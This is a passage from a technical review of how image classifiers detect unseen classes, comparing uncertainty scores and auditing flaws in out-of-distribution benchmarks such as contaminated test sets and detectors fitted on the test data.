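Here CE is cross-entropy, α sets the weight of the outliers, and "uniform" means equal probability for every class. With two classes, an outlier's loss in the second average is 0.69 if the model predicts 50% for each class, and 1.30 if it predicts 92% "dog".

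### Early results

Hendrycks and Gimpel found that networks for images, text and speech tended to be more confident on inputs they classified correctly than on their errors or on OOD inputs. Later papers reported improvements. *VOLTA* (Ray and Srivastava, 2026) cites a 2017 paper in which deep ensembles significantly outperformed Monte Carlo dropout on OOD inputs, and a 2019 paper in which the largest logit consistently outperformed confidence on large-scale problems. The best method also varied with the training data. In another 2019 comparison, ODIN, which adjusts the softmax and slightly alters the input, did best for networks trained on ImageNet, but the Mahalanobis distance was among the best for networks trained on photos of places.

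*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, an influential comparison by Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues published the same year, found that deep ensembles did best on most measures and that good calibration on familiar data did not guarantee good calibration on shifted data. Most of its tests used shifted versions of familiar classes, such as blurred photos, so the results are better evidence of how well a network's uncertainty predicts its errors than of how well it detects unseen classes.

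In an early experiment from 2018, evidential networks trained on handwritten digits were far more uncertain about pictures of letters than ensembles or dropout networks were.

### Comparisons since 2024

Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, reimplemented nineteen uncertainty methods and ran eighteen of them on ImageNet. Twelve of these produce a distribution over predictions, so the standard formula can split their uncertainty into an aleatoric and an epistemic part. The rank correlation between the two parts was between 0.78 and 0.99 for all twelve methods. Some correlation is unavoidable because ambiguous pictures are also relatively rare in ImageNet, but they estimate that this explains a correlation of at most 0.45.

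They also tested detection, using ImageNet photos with added noise, blur and similar corruptions as the OOD inputs. The Mahalanobis distance did best, but probably because it was the only method tuned on corruptions of the same strength; its advantage vanished when the corruptions were slightly stronger. Another method based on distance in feature space came last, with an AUROC of 0.675. For ensembles, scores based on disagreement between members were often not the best, although theory recommends them for detecting OOD inputs. None of these results directly concerns unseen classes, because a corrupted photo still shows a class the model was trained on.

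*Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* (Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier, 2025) tests three measures of epistemic uncertainty on classes absent from training. The networks were trained on CIFAR-10, and each measure is derived from a different loss function. The log loss gives mutual information, the squared error gives the variance of the members' probabilities summed over the classes, and the zero-one loss (1 for a wrong label, 0 for a right one) gives a measure of disagreement about the label. Mutual information performed best for dropout, ensembles and a Laplace approximation, which puts a Gaussian around the trained weights. With an ensemble, its AUROC was 0.860 on CIFAR-100 and 0.872 on the house numbers of SVHN, compared with 0.762 and 0.776 for the zero-one measure.

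The zero-one measure does worse because it ignores differences in confidence. Suppose one member assigns an image of an ostrich a 99% probability of being a dog, and another assigns it 60%. Both choose "dog", so the zero-one measure is zero, but the mutual information is 0.21 bits. Hofman and colleagues compare measures of epistemic uncertainty only with one another, so their results don't show that mutual information works better than plain confidence. Results on CIFAR-10 also transfer poorly to ImageNet. Mucsányi and colleagues ranked their methods on both datasets, and the two rankings had a correlation of 0.5 or less on nine of thirteen tasks.

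The training loss seems to matter less than one might expect. *A Systematic Comparison of Training Objectives for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Image Classification* (Genç, Özdemir and Akbaş, 2026) compares cross-entropy with three other losses on the same architecture, a ResNet-18. A prototype loss pulls the features of each class towards one typical point. A triplet loss makes a picture's features lie closer to those of its own class than to those of another. An average precision loss trains the network to rank members of a class above non-members. The table gives the AUROC on near-OOD and far-OOD pictures.

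| Training loss | CIFAR-10, near / far | CIFAR-100, near / far | ImageNet-200, near / far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.882 / 0.910 | 0.809 / 0.805 | 0.835 / 0.912 |
| Prototype | 0.879 / 0.913 | 0.800 / 0.799 | 0.808 / 0.897 |
| Triplet | 0.889 / 0.923 | 0.770 / 0.805 | 0.744 / 0.847 |
| Average precision | 0.888 / 0.923 | 0.793 / 0.777 | 0.825 / 0.905 |

Cross-entropy, the default, is never far behind and is clearly ahead on ImageNet-200, a version of ImageNet with 200 classes. The triplet loss detects well on CIFAR-10 but falls behind on ImageNet-200, where its accuracy on the familiar classes is also much lower (68%, against 87% for cross-entropy). Each loss came with its own scoring rule, so the table compares pairs of loss and score. Far-OOD pictures are not always easier to detect. Networks trained on CIFAR-100 with cross-entropy detect digits, house numbers, textures and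 scenes no better than photos much like their training data.

Ray and Srivastava compared ten methods with their own simplified network. Their network's calibration error on CIFAR-10 was 0.010, compared with 0.044 to 0.102 for the others. Its AUROC for detection was 0.802, which is unremarkable compared with the CIFAR-10 column above, although the OOD data differed and included random noise. A network can evidently be very well calibrated on familiar classes without being very good at detection.

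Nobody knows the correct class probabilities for real photos. *Calibrated and uncertain?* (Grefsrud, Buanes and Blaser, 2025) therefore uses artificial data with two input numbers and two overlapping classes, so that the correct probabilities can be calculated at every point. It tests an ensemble, a variant with a loss that encourages disagreement, an evidential network, Monte Carlo dropout and two Bayesian methods that don't use neural networks. All six were reasonably well calibrated where there was plenty of data.

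Far from the data, the four deep learning methods mostly gave one class a probability close to 100%, with an uncertainty close to zero. The theory of ReLU networks predicts this result, which shows that several networks can extrapolate to the same extreme answer. A Gaussian process stayed near 50/50 with high uncertainty. Replacing ReLU with a bounded function only sometimes raised the networks' uncertainty far from the data.

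Grefsrud and colleagues also repeated the test with two classes that had identical distributions, so the correct prediction was 50/50 everywhere. The evidential network could predict 50/50 far from the data, but with an uncertainty near zero, as if it had been trained on many examples there. The Gaussian process also failed, because its uncertainty fell to almost zero everywhere as the amount of data grew.

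The experiment tests distant points rather than a new class, and high confidence at such points can be correct. On one of the two main datasets, the networks' confidence at the outer edge of the data matched the true class frequencies almost perfectly, while the Gaussian process's confidence was too low.

### The argument that these scores measure the wrong thing

Li and colleagues argue that better scores of this kind will not solve the problem. Scores based on logits reflect how unsure a network is about which familiar label to give, and scores based on features reflect whether its internal numbers are unusual. Neither measures the probability that the picture comes from a different source. The description of logit scores fits confidence and entropy better than energy, which also depends on the overall size of the logits, but energy had much the same failures in their tests.

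A ResNet-18 trained on the airplanes, cats and trucks of CIFAR-10 classified those three classes with 95% accuracy and was then given dogs. The dogs' features overlapped almost entirely with the cats', and the Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from the familiar classes with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing. This makes sense, because features that distinguish cats from airplanes and trucks need not distinguish cats from dogs. Resemblance is a weaker explanation for a second example, in which a small network trained on cars and trucks labelled dogs as trucks, with the same spread of confidence as for real trucks.

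Both networks were trained on only two or three classes, so they had little need for varied features. To test the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the features of four trained networks to tell images of familiar classes from images of new ones. The classifier was given examples of both, whereas a real detector has no examples of the new classes. Even so, it could not separate the two cleanly on the hardest test set, which contained photos of other ImageNet categories. The researchers call the remaining error irreducible for any method that uses those features, which is a little too strong, since a non-linear classifier might separate features that a linear one can't.

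The features also contain much information that is irrelevant to detecting a given kind of novelty. When the researchers kept only the 32 to 256 directions in feature space that worked best for a particular OOD dataset, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the directions that helped with one dataset made detection worse on others, so a designer can't choose them without knowing what the new images will be. This illustrates the result that the best detector is a likelihood ratio, which depends on the distribution of the OOD inputs as well as that of the training classes.

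Logit-based scores also reject images of classes the model was trained on. Many ImageNet photos show objects from several classes, such as a desk, a keyboard and a mouse, and a good classifier should divide its probability among them. Li and colleagues used human annotations to find such photos, but when they tried to separate them from photos of new classes, the AUROC was only about 0.6. A more accurate network would not necessarily do better, because uncertainty is the correct response to a photo with several classes.

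The opposite error occurred with pictures of striped textures. ImageNet has no class for stripes, but a ResNet-50 was often highly confident about them, and the scores separated them from familiar photos no better than chance. Across fourteen networks and three OOD datasets, confidence had an average FPR@95 of 66.5%, and the averages for the largest logit, entropy and energy were all above 60%, so well over half of the new pictures were wrongly accepted as familiar.

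They report similar failures for a language model that decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. With a second dataset of sentence pairs, the FPR@95 was at least 95% for every score. This is weaker evidence of failure than it looks, because the second dataset uses the same three labels. A confident answer there may well be right, and accepting it would then do no harm.

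### Whether the usual remedies help

Adding the Mahalanobis distance to the confidence improved detection of textures for some networks, but gave no clear benefit on the other out-of-distribution datasets. If an image from an unseen class has the same features as one from a training class, it also has the same logits, because the network computes the logits from the features.

Li and colleagues tested their claim that epistemic uncertainty becomes less useful for detecting unseen classes as data from familiar classes accumulate. They took the features of a trained ResNet-18, fitted a last layer for three classes (airplane, dog and truck) and estimated the uncertainty in its weights with a Laplace approximation. With more training data, the range of plausible weights narrowed, and the Bayesian method's detection performance fell toward that of an ordinary classifier using only the best-fitting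 weights, but not below it.

The researchers argue that this conclusion extends to ensembles, but they do not run a matching experiment. The effect is probably strongest for a single linear layer on fixed features, because such a layer has few ways to fit the familiar data and still make different predictions on other inputs. Whole networks have more freedom, and Young's construction with a hidden coin shows that uncertainty about new inputs can remain even with unlimited familiar data.

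Outlier exposure, tested by training a CIFAR-10 network with a large set of other photos as outliers, improved detection of most of the new classes. It failed to help only on the MNIST digits, which look nothing like those photos. However, it made the network less accurate on familiar classes. Accuracy fell on the original test set, and on corrupted photos and photos from other collections it was more than 10% lower than after ordinary training. Lower confidence alone would not reduce accuracy, because the highest probability still decides the label. Training the network to be unsure about a wide range of photos must also have changed which labels it gives.

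An additional "other" class also works only when its training examples resemble the unseen classes the network meets later. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "other". The network then put bottles and cans, which resemble cups, in "other", but did not do the same for hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines.

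Detection improves only slowly as networks get larger. The largest model compared was a version of DINOv2, a vision transformer that learnt its features from a huge collection of internet images. Even with this model, the linear classifier that had seen examples of the new classes fell more than 5 percentage points short of a perfect AUROC on the hardest test set. The best practical score did worse still, and irrelevant features caused much of that gap.

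Generative models can also fail to detect unseen classes. Suppose a collection of pets contains 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat, with equal numbers of dogs and cats. A model that learns how common each breed is will correctly rate any given dog as about 100 times rarer than any given cat, but this doesn't help it detect an ostrich. Li and colleagues saw a similar conflict in practice. When they deliberately worsened the fit of Gaussian distributions to ImageNet features, detection of new classes steadily improved. A modern image generator trained on ImageNet did reasonably well at detecting new classes in wildlife photos but failed badly on textures, which it could often reconstruct accurately despite never having seen them.

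### Evidence that ordinary classifiers detect new classes

A score that measures the wrong thing can still be useful if it usually goes along with the right one, just as doctors use a thermometer to help detect infection. With cross-entropy training, the AUROC of 0.91 on ImageNet-200's far-OOD images is a good result for a small network using one of the simplest scores available.

*Open-Set Recognition* (Vaze, Han and colleagues, 2021) provides the best evidence that a network that is better at telling its own classes apart is also better at rejecting others. The reverse was plausible, since a network could become more accurate by specialising in the classes it knows. On the standard small benchmarks, the correlation between accuracy on known classes and AUROC for detecting new ones was 0.95. Across different architectures trained on ImageNet, it was 0.88 for new classes close to the familiar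 ones and 0.63 for more distant ones. Within the ResNet family, it was at least 0.99 for both.

They then used this to improve the baseline. On a benchmark with 20 known and 180 unknown classes, the published AUROC for plain confidence was 0.577. Longer training, more varied changes to the training images and similar measures raised it to 0.827, and scoring by the largest logit raised it to 0.830. The best specialised method had reached 0.793. When a leading specialised method was given the same training improvements, it performed almost the same on average as the improved baseline. So some of the progress that earlier papers credited to new detection methods may have come from better classifiers.

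Vaze and colleagues' explanation is less convincing than their result. They suggest that more accurate networks are better calibrated, and so are less confident when they are likely to be wrong. However, calibration on known classes does not limit a network's confidence on other classes. It seems more likely that networks which separate their own classes well have learnt more varied features, some of which also respond differently to new classes. The airplane, cat and truck network fits this explanation, because the task on which it was accurate needed few features.

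Li and colleagues found much the same relation in 54 networks. Detection improved roughly in line with accuracy until accuracy reached about 75%, after which the pretraining data mattered more. They recommend pretraining a classifier on many classes if it will be used as a detector. Part of the benefit may not be real, though, because some of the best networks in both studies had been pretrained on the supposedly new classes.

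The two sides therefore disagree more about how much error is acceptable than about the data. To make the test harder, Vaze and colleagues chose unseen classes by their distance from the known ones in ImageNet's tree of categories, or by visible attributes such as the shape of a bird's bill. With the largest logit as the score, the AUROC on ImageNet was 0.787 for the distant classes and 0.728 for the close ones. An AUROC of 0.728 means that in about 27% of random pairs, the detector ranks a picture from an unseen class as more familiar than one from a known class. That error rate might be acceptable for choosing which photos a person should check, but not if the detector alone decides when a car should brake.

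Hofman and colleagues briefly cite the objection as a reason not to treat their result for mutual information as universal, because the ranking of methods depends on how researchers construct the OOD examples. They don't dispute the objection, but they keep detection as a test.

### What the classifier should answer instead

All these comparisons assume that a good method is as uncertain as possible about a new class, and outlier exposure even trains models to give equal probabilities. But to someone who knows only digits, the letter B looks much more like an 8 than a 2, and could also reasonably be a 1 and a 3 squashed together. A digit classifier that gives every digit a probability of 10% leaves out these resemblances.

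Outlier exposure would penalise a network for giving a higher probability to the digit that a letter resembles. If the letter B is among the outliers and the network gives 8 a probability of 55% and every other digit 5%, the outlier loss is 2.76, compared with 2.30 for equal probabilities. The evidential networks that were very uncertain about letters may have been too uncertain about some of them, although this counts as a success in the usual tests.

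The conflict disappears if the classifier outputs both how likely the picture is to show a digit and which digit it would be if so. Open-set recognition, as Vaze and colleagues define it, already has this form. Evidential networks could provide similar information. With 2 units of evidence for 8 and none for the other digits, the formula gives 8 a probability of 25% and each other digit about 8%, with an overall uncertainty of 0.83. The output would then favor 8, while the high uncertainty would show that there is little evidence for it.

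The shape alone doesn't determine the first of the two numbers. Suppose a certain mark is 20 times as common among handwritten Bs as among 8s. In a postcode where the two characters are equally frequent, the probability that the mark is an 8 is 1 in 21, or about 5%. In the amount box of a cheque, where 8s might outnumber Bs by 1,000 to 1, the probability is 98%. A digit classifier that receives only the mark can't distinguish the two cases, but 8 is the best label it can output in both.

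## Checks on the benchmarks used for unseen classes

The AUROC for unseen classes depends on which pictures the researcher counts as unseen. In a class split, these pictures come from held-out classes of the training dataset, so they share a source with the familiar pictures and differ from them mainly in class. But a class split leaves fewer classes to train on, for example six of the ten in CIFAR-10 when four are held out, and the result depends on which classes the researcher holds out.

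Taking the unseen classes from a second dataset keeps the task large, but the two datasets differ in more than their classes. Suppose the pets are colour photos from phones and the ostriches come from a zoo's black-and-white camera. A score that measures only colour would have an AUROC of 1, but it would accept a colour photo of an ostrich and reject a black-and-white photo of a cat. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) left out two older test sets because visible artefacts in the images made detection trivial. The second dataset may also contain some of the familiar classes.

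### Problems with class splits

In *Testing the Test*, Ascárate, Lebrat and colleagues (2026) examined class splits for anomaly detectors trained without labels. They held out each of a dataset's ten classes in turn and fitted three standard detectors to the other nine. They did this with raw pixels and with the codes of an autoencoder, a network that compresses images. The ten splits and three detectors gave 30 results for each dataset and type of input.

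On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures, only one of the 30 results with pixels had an AUROC below 0.5, which is worse than guessing. On both CIFAR-10 and Imagenette, a ten-class part of ImageNet, 13 of 30 results with pixels and 15 of 30 with codes were below 0.5. Some of the Imagenette results may be noise, since a third or more were within 0.05 of chance, but only one of the CIFAR-10 results with codes was that close. Reversing the score would not help, because it would have to be reversed for only some new classes, and a user doesn't know which classes will appear.

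Ascárate and colleagues attribute this to overlap between classes. In CIFAR-10, 76% of a picture's nearest neighbours in pixel space belong to other classes, compared with 24% in Fashion-MNIST. If the classes were completely mixed, the figure would be about 90%, so CIFAR-10 pictures hardly group by class in pixel space. They group much better in a trained classifier's features, so we can infer little from the audit about the class splits researchers use to test classifiers. The audit also averages over the three detectors, so it doesn't show whether their ranking changed.

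A class split also fails if the training data include the class that was meant to be held out. Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, found this problem while testing a detector on scanned documents. The detector had an AUROC of 0.326 for memos, the supposed new class. But the network had been trained on memos, and the data used to fit the detector also included them, so the detector correctly scored them as familiar. Balachandran then deleted the memos and retrained the network.

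| Detector | AUROC with memos in training | AUROC after removing them |
|---|---|---|
| Response to switching off parts of the network | 0.326 | 0.911 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.555 | 0.937 |
| Distance to nearest neighbours | 0.634 | 0.924 |

The correction also swapped the two leading detectors, although the gap between them afterwards is small.

Balachandran based a test on this mistake. It raises an alarm when a simple classifier given the labels separates the "new" class almost perfectly (an AUROC of at least 0.95) but the better of two ordinary detectors stays below 0.65. In trials on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 networks, the test caught 18 of 20 deliberate leaks and raised one false alarm in 32 clean cases. The overlap measure from *Testing the Test* did not separate the leaks from the clean cases, because a leaked class can form its own distinct cluster.

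Balachandran then checked 24 standard pairings of a trained network with a second dataset. The check raised only one alarm, for a CIFAR-100 network tested on CIFAR-10, and it was false because those classes are hard to tell apart. Published comparisons between datasets therefore seem free of this error. The earlier paper on document detection didn't have it either, since its new class had been held out correctly.

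### Familiar objects in supposedly new pictures

A more common flaw in second datasets is that some of their pictures show classes the model was trained on. For *In or Out?* (2023), Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein inspected 400 random pictures from each of the usual test sets for ImageNet classifiers, looking for objects from ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The table gives the share of pictures that contained one, leaving out unclear cases.

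| Test set | Pictures with a familiar object |
|---|---|
| Places | 59.5% |
| Species | 57.0% |
| SSB-easy | 53.4% |
| SSB-hard | 41.6% |
| COOD | 38.2% |
| ImageNet-1K-OOD | 32.1% |
| 360OpenSetClasses | 26.9% |
| Textures | 25.6% |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% |

Sometimes a whole category matched a training class under another name, as with "hayfield" in Places and "hay" in ImageNet. In other cases, an image happened to include an object from a training class, such as a plane in a picture of the sky or a zebra in a picture chosen for its stripes.

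Suppose that 20% of a benchmark's "new" pictures show familiar classes and that a perfect detector scores them like any other familiar picture. When compared with familiar pictures, the truly new 80% are ranked correctly every time, but the other 20% only half the time. The detector's AUROC is therefore 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9. Its FPR@95 is 19% instead of zero, because it accepts 95% of that 20% as familiar.

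If a share p of the supposedly unseen pictures shows familiar objects, a detector that recognises those objects and has a true AUROC of A will score (1 − p)A + p/2. If every detector recognises them, the differences between detectors shrink but their order stays the same. The order can change only if some detectors recognise the familiar objects and others miss them. Suppose one detector has a true AUROC of 0.95 and recognises them, while another has 0.93 and ranks them as foreign in 80% of comparisons. With p = 0.2, the worse detector scores 0.90 and the better one 0.86.

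Bitterwolf and colleagues show an example of this in a picture of a flying fox, a kind of bat that ImageNet lacks, with oranges in the background. A strong vision transformer recognised the oranges, which are an ImageNet class, confidently enough that the detector accepted the picture. This counted as an error. A weaker ResNet-50 classified the picture as a squirrel monkey, but with so little confidence that the detector rejected it, which counted as a success.

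The formula overstates the damage in practice. It implies that a perfect detector would reach only 0.73 on SSB-easy, the set of distant classes that Vaze and colleagues built, but their largest-logit score had already reached 0.787. Many of the familiar objects are probably small, partly hidden or unusual, so detectors still score those pictures as somewhat unfamiliar.

*Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) allows a more direct estimate. It tests 21 detectors with EVA02-L, a large vision transformer, on the eleven test sets, both in full and after removing the pictures with familiar objects. On Species, ViM, which combines features and logits, had an AUROC of 0.884 on the full set and 0.974 on the clean part. If the familiar pictures had scored like ordinary ones, the formula would have given about 0.70 for the full set.

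The effect is larger at a fixed threshold. Averaged over the eleven sets, the lowest FPR@95 for any detector fell from 22.6% to 12.2% after cleaning. A different detector was best on seven sets by FPR@95 and on four by AUROC. Some of these changes may be due to chance, since the cleaned sets have only 151 to 383 pictures each.

### NINCO

Bitterwolf and colleagues built a replacement called NINCO, short for "No ImageNet Class Objects". It has 5,879 pictures in 64 classes, and they checked every picture themselves. They found that only a relative version of the Mahalanobis distance and scores based on the angle between feature vectors improved on plain confidence fairly consistently across networks.

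Averages hide large differences in detection between unseen classes. A vision transformer scored with the Mahalanobis distance was the best detector tested overall, yet it accepted 98% of Galápagos fur seals as belonging to a known class, usually sea lions. It also accepted 84% of doughnuts, which it tended to confuse with bagels, and 73% of chicken quesadillas, which it confused with burritos. These mistakes fit the idea that a network labels an unseen object as the known class whose features it shares.

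A similar transformer with a longer list of classes, including "fur seal", labelled 92% of the same fur seal pictures correctly, which also shows that the cause was not a lack of visible differences.

Some detectors that did well on photos failed on much simpler pictures. With one convolutional network, a detector based on the Mahalanobis distance accepted every solid black, white or grey picture as familiar, while one based only on the network's confidence rejected them all. A blocked or broken camera could easily produce such pictures.

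### New classes without a new style

Removing familiar objects does not remove differences in style. *ImageNet-OOD* (Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky, 2023) took its new classes from ImageNet-21K, the larger collection that the 1,000 ImageNet classes come from, so that both sets of pictures had been gathered in the same way. It excluded classes that contain, or belong to, a familiar class, and classes that people can't tell from a familiar one by eye, such as violas, which look like violins. This left 31,807 pictures in 637 classes.

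The table compares the results with those on OpenImage-O, which comes from a different photo collection. Each figure is an AUROC averaged over 13 convolutional networks. Before computing a score, ASH removes the smallest features and ReAct caps the largest.

| Score | OpenImage-O | ImageNet-OOD |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.846 | 0.798 |
| Largest logit | 0.879 | 0.805 |
| Energy | 0.876 | 0.799 |
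| ViM | 0.889 | 0.798 |
| ASH | 0.901 | 0.795 |
| ReAct | 0.827 | 0.634 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.760 | 0.648 |

ASH scores 0.055 higher than confidence on OpenImage-O but 0.003 lower on ImageNet-OOD. None of the eight alternatives to confidence that were tested beat it by as much as 0.01 on ImageNet-OOD. The new classes in ImageNet-OOD may also be closer to the familiar ones, so the drop alone doesn't prove that the earlier gains came from style.

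However, further tests support that explanation. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky compared new classes with artistic renditions of known ones, matched for distance from the training images. Energy, ViM and ReAct gave the renditions higher novelty scores. The researchers also tested whether each score could distinguish photos of new classes from sketches of known ones. Every AUROC was below 0.5, with confidence at 0.464 and ViM at 0.318, so the detectors more often than not ranked a sketch of a known class as more novel than a photo of a new one.

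One example is a photo of an ostrich, a familiar class for an ImageNet network. Every score tested ranked the original photo as more familiar than 99% of the ImageNet-OOD pictures. When the researchers zoomed in on the bird, the network still classified it as an ostrich with 98% confidence. Ranked by confidence, the zoomed-in photo was still more familiar than 95% of the ImageNet-OOD pictures, but ranked by ViM and ReAct, it was more familiar than only about 61%. Although this is a single picture, it clearly shows the detectors responding to the framing even though the label was still right.

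They also ran the detectors on five networks with random weights, which had not learnt any classes. A sound benchmark should then give an AUROC of about 0.5, and ImageNet-OOD did. But the detectors scored blurred photos as unfamiliar and noisy ones as familiar, so their scores can depend on a picture's appearance even when the network is untrained.

ImageNet-OOD contains no unseen animals, because its creators removed all living things to avoid ambiguous categories. The result also seems to depend on the network. On NINCO, whose classes are mostly species, the Mahalanobis distance detected unseen classes clearly better than confidence did for a vision transformer first trained on ImageNet-21K. The 13 networks in the table were trained only on the 1,000 ImageNet classes.

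### OpenOOD and the current figures

Researchers used to choose their own test sets and settings, which made their results hard to compare. OpenOOD standardizes both. Its first version mistakenly included some classes in both the training outliers and the test sets. Version 1.5 removes this overlap and covers about 40 methods. OpenOOD's public leaderboard, *A standardized benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, went online in June 2023.

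For CIFAR-10, OpenOOD follows the usual convention, treating CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet as near-OOD and digits, house numbers, textures and scenes as far-OOD. ImageNet's 1,000 classes are so varied that Zhang and colleagues could not separate near from far by meaning. They instead called a test set near if detectors did badly on it, so the gap in scores between near and far on ImageNet is partly a result of the definition. The table gives AUROCs for some of the methods.

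| Score | CIFAR-10, near / far | ImageNet-200, near / far | ImageNet, near / far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.880 / 0.907 | 0.833 / 0.901 | 0.760 / 0.852 |
| Energy | 0.876 / 0.912 | 0.825 / 0.909 | 0.759 / 0.895 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.906 / 0.930 | 0.816 / 0.932 | 0.711 / 0.902 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.842 / 0.897 | 0.619 / 0.747 | 0.554 / 0.743 |
| ReAct | 0.871 / 0.904 | 0.819 / 0.923 | 0.774 / 0.937 |
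| ASH | 0.753 / 0.785 | 0.824 / 0.939 | 0.782 / 0.957 |

ASH is the best of these six methods on ImageNet and the worst on CIFAR-10, so no method is best on both. On ImageNet, ASH beats confidence by 0.105 in the far group and 0.022 in the near group, which fits the finding that much of its advantage has little to do with new classes.

The near figures for ImageNet are also too low because they average results on NINCO with results on SSB-hard, where about 42% of the pictures contain an object from a class the model was trained on.

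More recent figures are much higher. In tests by Rozumnyi and colleagues, EVA02-L reached an AUROC of 0.927 on SSB-hard and 0.967 on NINCO, an average of 0.947 for the near group. It averaged 0.976 on the three far sets. Most of the improvement in the near group comes from the network, since a ResNet-50 with the same 21 detectors to choose from averaged 0.824.

These figures slightly overstate the detectors' performance, because Rozumnyi and colleagues picked the best detector for each test set after seeing the results. EVA02-L was also trained on the labels of ImageNet-21K, the source of SSB-hard's classes, so many of those classes were not really unseen. On NINCO, Bitterwolf and colleagues found no sign that this kind of pretraining helped more with classes that overlapped with the pretraining data.

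### Detectors fitted to the test dataset

Researchers fit some detectors on out-of-distribution (OOD) pictures and usually test them on other pictures from the same OOD dataset. Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset identity, not novelty*, point out that this test can't distinguish a detector that recognises new classes from one that recognises the dataset. They refitted the detectors using only OOD datasets other than the test dataset, then compared the two versions on the same pictures.

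The table gives the average AUROC over 11 ImageNet networks and six CIFAR-100 architectures. Each cell lists the figure for a detector that has seen part of the test dataset, then the figure for one that has not. The exception is the single constant, which researchers choose on a validation set that OpenOOD provides.

| What is fitted on OOD pictures | ImageNet | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.891 / 0.891 | 0.808 / 0.808 |
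| One constant | 0.894 / 0.894 | 0.807 / 0.807 |
| Weights for 13 summary measures | 0.921 / 0.902 | 0.852 / 0.804 |
| A linear map on all the features | 0.989 / 0.917 | 0.945 / 0.747 |

On ImageNet, the linear map seems to gain 0.098 over the unfitted score, but only about a quarter of that gain remains on a dataset it wasn't fitted on. On CIFAR-100, the linear map looks best by a wide margin, but it does worse than the unfitted score when tested the same way.

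A linear detector does worse on an OOD dataset when it is fitted on other datasets because it learns a different direction. The average features of each OOD dataset lie some distance d from those of the familiar pictures, in some direction. A detector fitted on that dataset learns its direction, while one fitted on other datasets learns the direction they have in common. If the angle between the two directions is θ, the detector's separation of new from familiar pictures falls from d to d cos θ. Here d is in units of the spread of the features, which the formula assumes is the same for both groups. With d = 3 and cos θ = 0.4, the separation falls to 1.2 and the AUROC from 0.98 to 0.80. With cos θ = 0.9, the AUROC falls only to 0.97. Across 274 combinations of network and input, the predicted loss had a rank correlation of 0.973 with the measured loss.

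How much a detector loses when the test dataset is left out of fitting depends mainly on whether it has information about which familiar class a picture is close to. Lee and Kang fitted one detector on a picture's distances to all the class averages, and another on the same distances sorted by size, which removes the information about which class each distance belongs to. On ImageNet, leaving out the test dataset lowered the unsorted version's result by 0.083 and the sorted version's by 0.031. If the new pictures in one dataset all resemble clocks, a detector fitted on unsorted distances can learn to treat anything like a clock as new, which is useless for the next dataset.

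The loss shrank as more OOD datasets were added to the fitting, and it was still shrinking when the datasets ran out, so a large and varied collection might reduce it further.

Lee and Kang did not test outlier exposure, but the same doubt applies to it. In OpenOOD it has the best near-OOD result on CIFAR-10, with an AUROC of 0.948. Its training outliers and Tiny ImageNet, one of the two near-OOD test sets, contain different classes but both come from ImageNet.

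### New classes from inside ImageNet

Rozumnyi and colleagues took images of new classes from ImageNet's own validation set, so the source did not change. Some pictures in that set are mislabelled and show things outside its 1,000 classes, such as a fish called a Denison barb that was labelled "electric ray". An earlier project had relabelled the whole set and left 2,597 pictures without a class. Trained annotators reviewed these and agreed that 655 clearly showed something new. Another 962 contained a familiar class, and the remaining 980 were too unclear to use.

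Detection on these 655 pictures is poor. Across eight networks and 21 detectors, the lowest FPR@95 was 64.4%. EVA02-L, which accepted 16.9% of NINCO and 18.8% of ImageNet-OOD, accepted 65.0% here. The small sample can't explain this, since its margin of error is under four percentage points.

The difference shouldn't all be attributed to the shared source, though. People had already mistaken every one of these pictures for a familiar class, so the set consists of lookalikes, and more than half show a close relative of the class on the label. The result is better read as an estimate for the hardest new classes than as a correction to the figures for typical ones.

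The ranking of methods changed less than the error rates. Versions of the Mahalanobis distance performed best for six of the eight networks, as they often did on the cleaned older sets. Their lead over plain confidence ranged from about 5 to 16 percentage points.

### Results that survive

The finding that ordinary classifiers can detect many unseen classes still holds, and contaminated test sets had understated it. The link between a network's accuracy and its ability to detect new classes also holds when plain confidence is the detector. Vaze and colleagues found this link partly on badly contaminated test sets, but on NINCO, too, detection errors fell roughly in step with rising accuracy. The link disappears when each network uses its best detector, and the kind of pretraining then matters more.

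Most claims that one score beats another by a few hundredths of AUROC are unreliable unless they also hold on NINCO or ImageNet-OOD. The best-supported exception is newer versions of the Mahalanobis distance, used with large pretrained networks. Even then, a user would need a separate check for blank images.

The problem Lee and Kang found does not affect methods that use only the training classes or that tune a single constant on a separate validation set. Results from detectors fitted on the test dataset are still useful for estimating how much information the features contain, but they don't show how well a detector will do on an unexpected class.

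## Experiments outside classification: regression, segmentation and object detection

The benchmarks described so far all depend on a list of classes. A network trained to estimate the weights of cats and dogs from photos has no such list, so it could still be right about an ostrich. A photo can be new to this network because it shows a new kind of thing, or because the correct weight lies outside the range of the training labels, as an ostrich's does. The second case is the nearest equivalent of an unseen class.

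A standard regression network outputs no measure of uncertainty, not even a misleading confidence score that a user could threshold, so experiments on regression must first add a margin of error to the predictions.

### What the loss leaves open

As described earlier, the network usually outputs a mean μ and a variance σ², and training with the Gaussian negative log-likelihood loss pushes σ towards the typical error on familiar photos. A 90% prediction interval then runs from μ − 1.645σ to μ + 1.645σ. For a mean of 20 kg and a σ of 6 kg, that is about 10 to 30 kg.

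The training loss is an average over the training photos. Each term contains the predicted mean and variance for only one of those photos, so no term contains the variance for an ostrich. Two networks that make the same predictions for every training photo therefore have the same loss, even if one predicts a σ of 1 kg for the ostrich and the other predicts 50 kg. The σ a network predicts for the ostrich depends on how it extrapolates.

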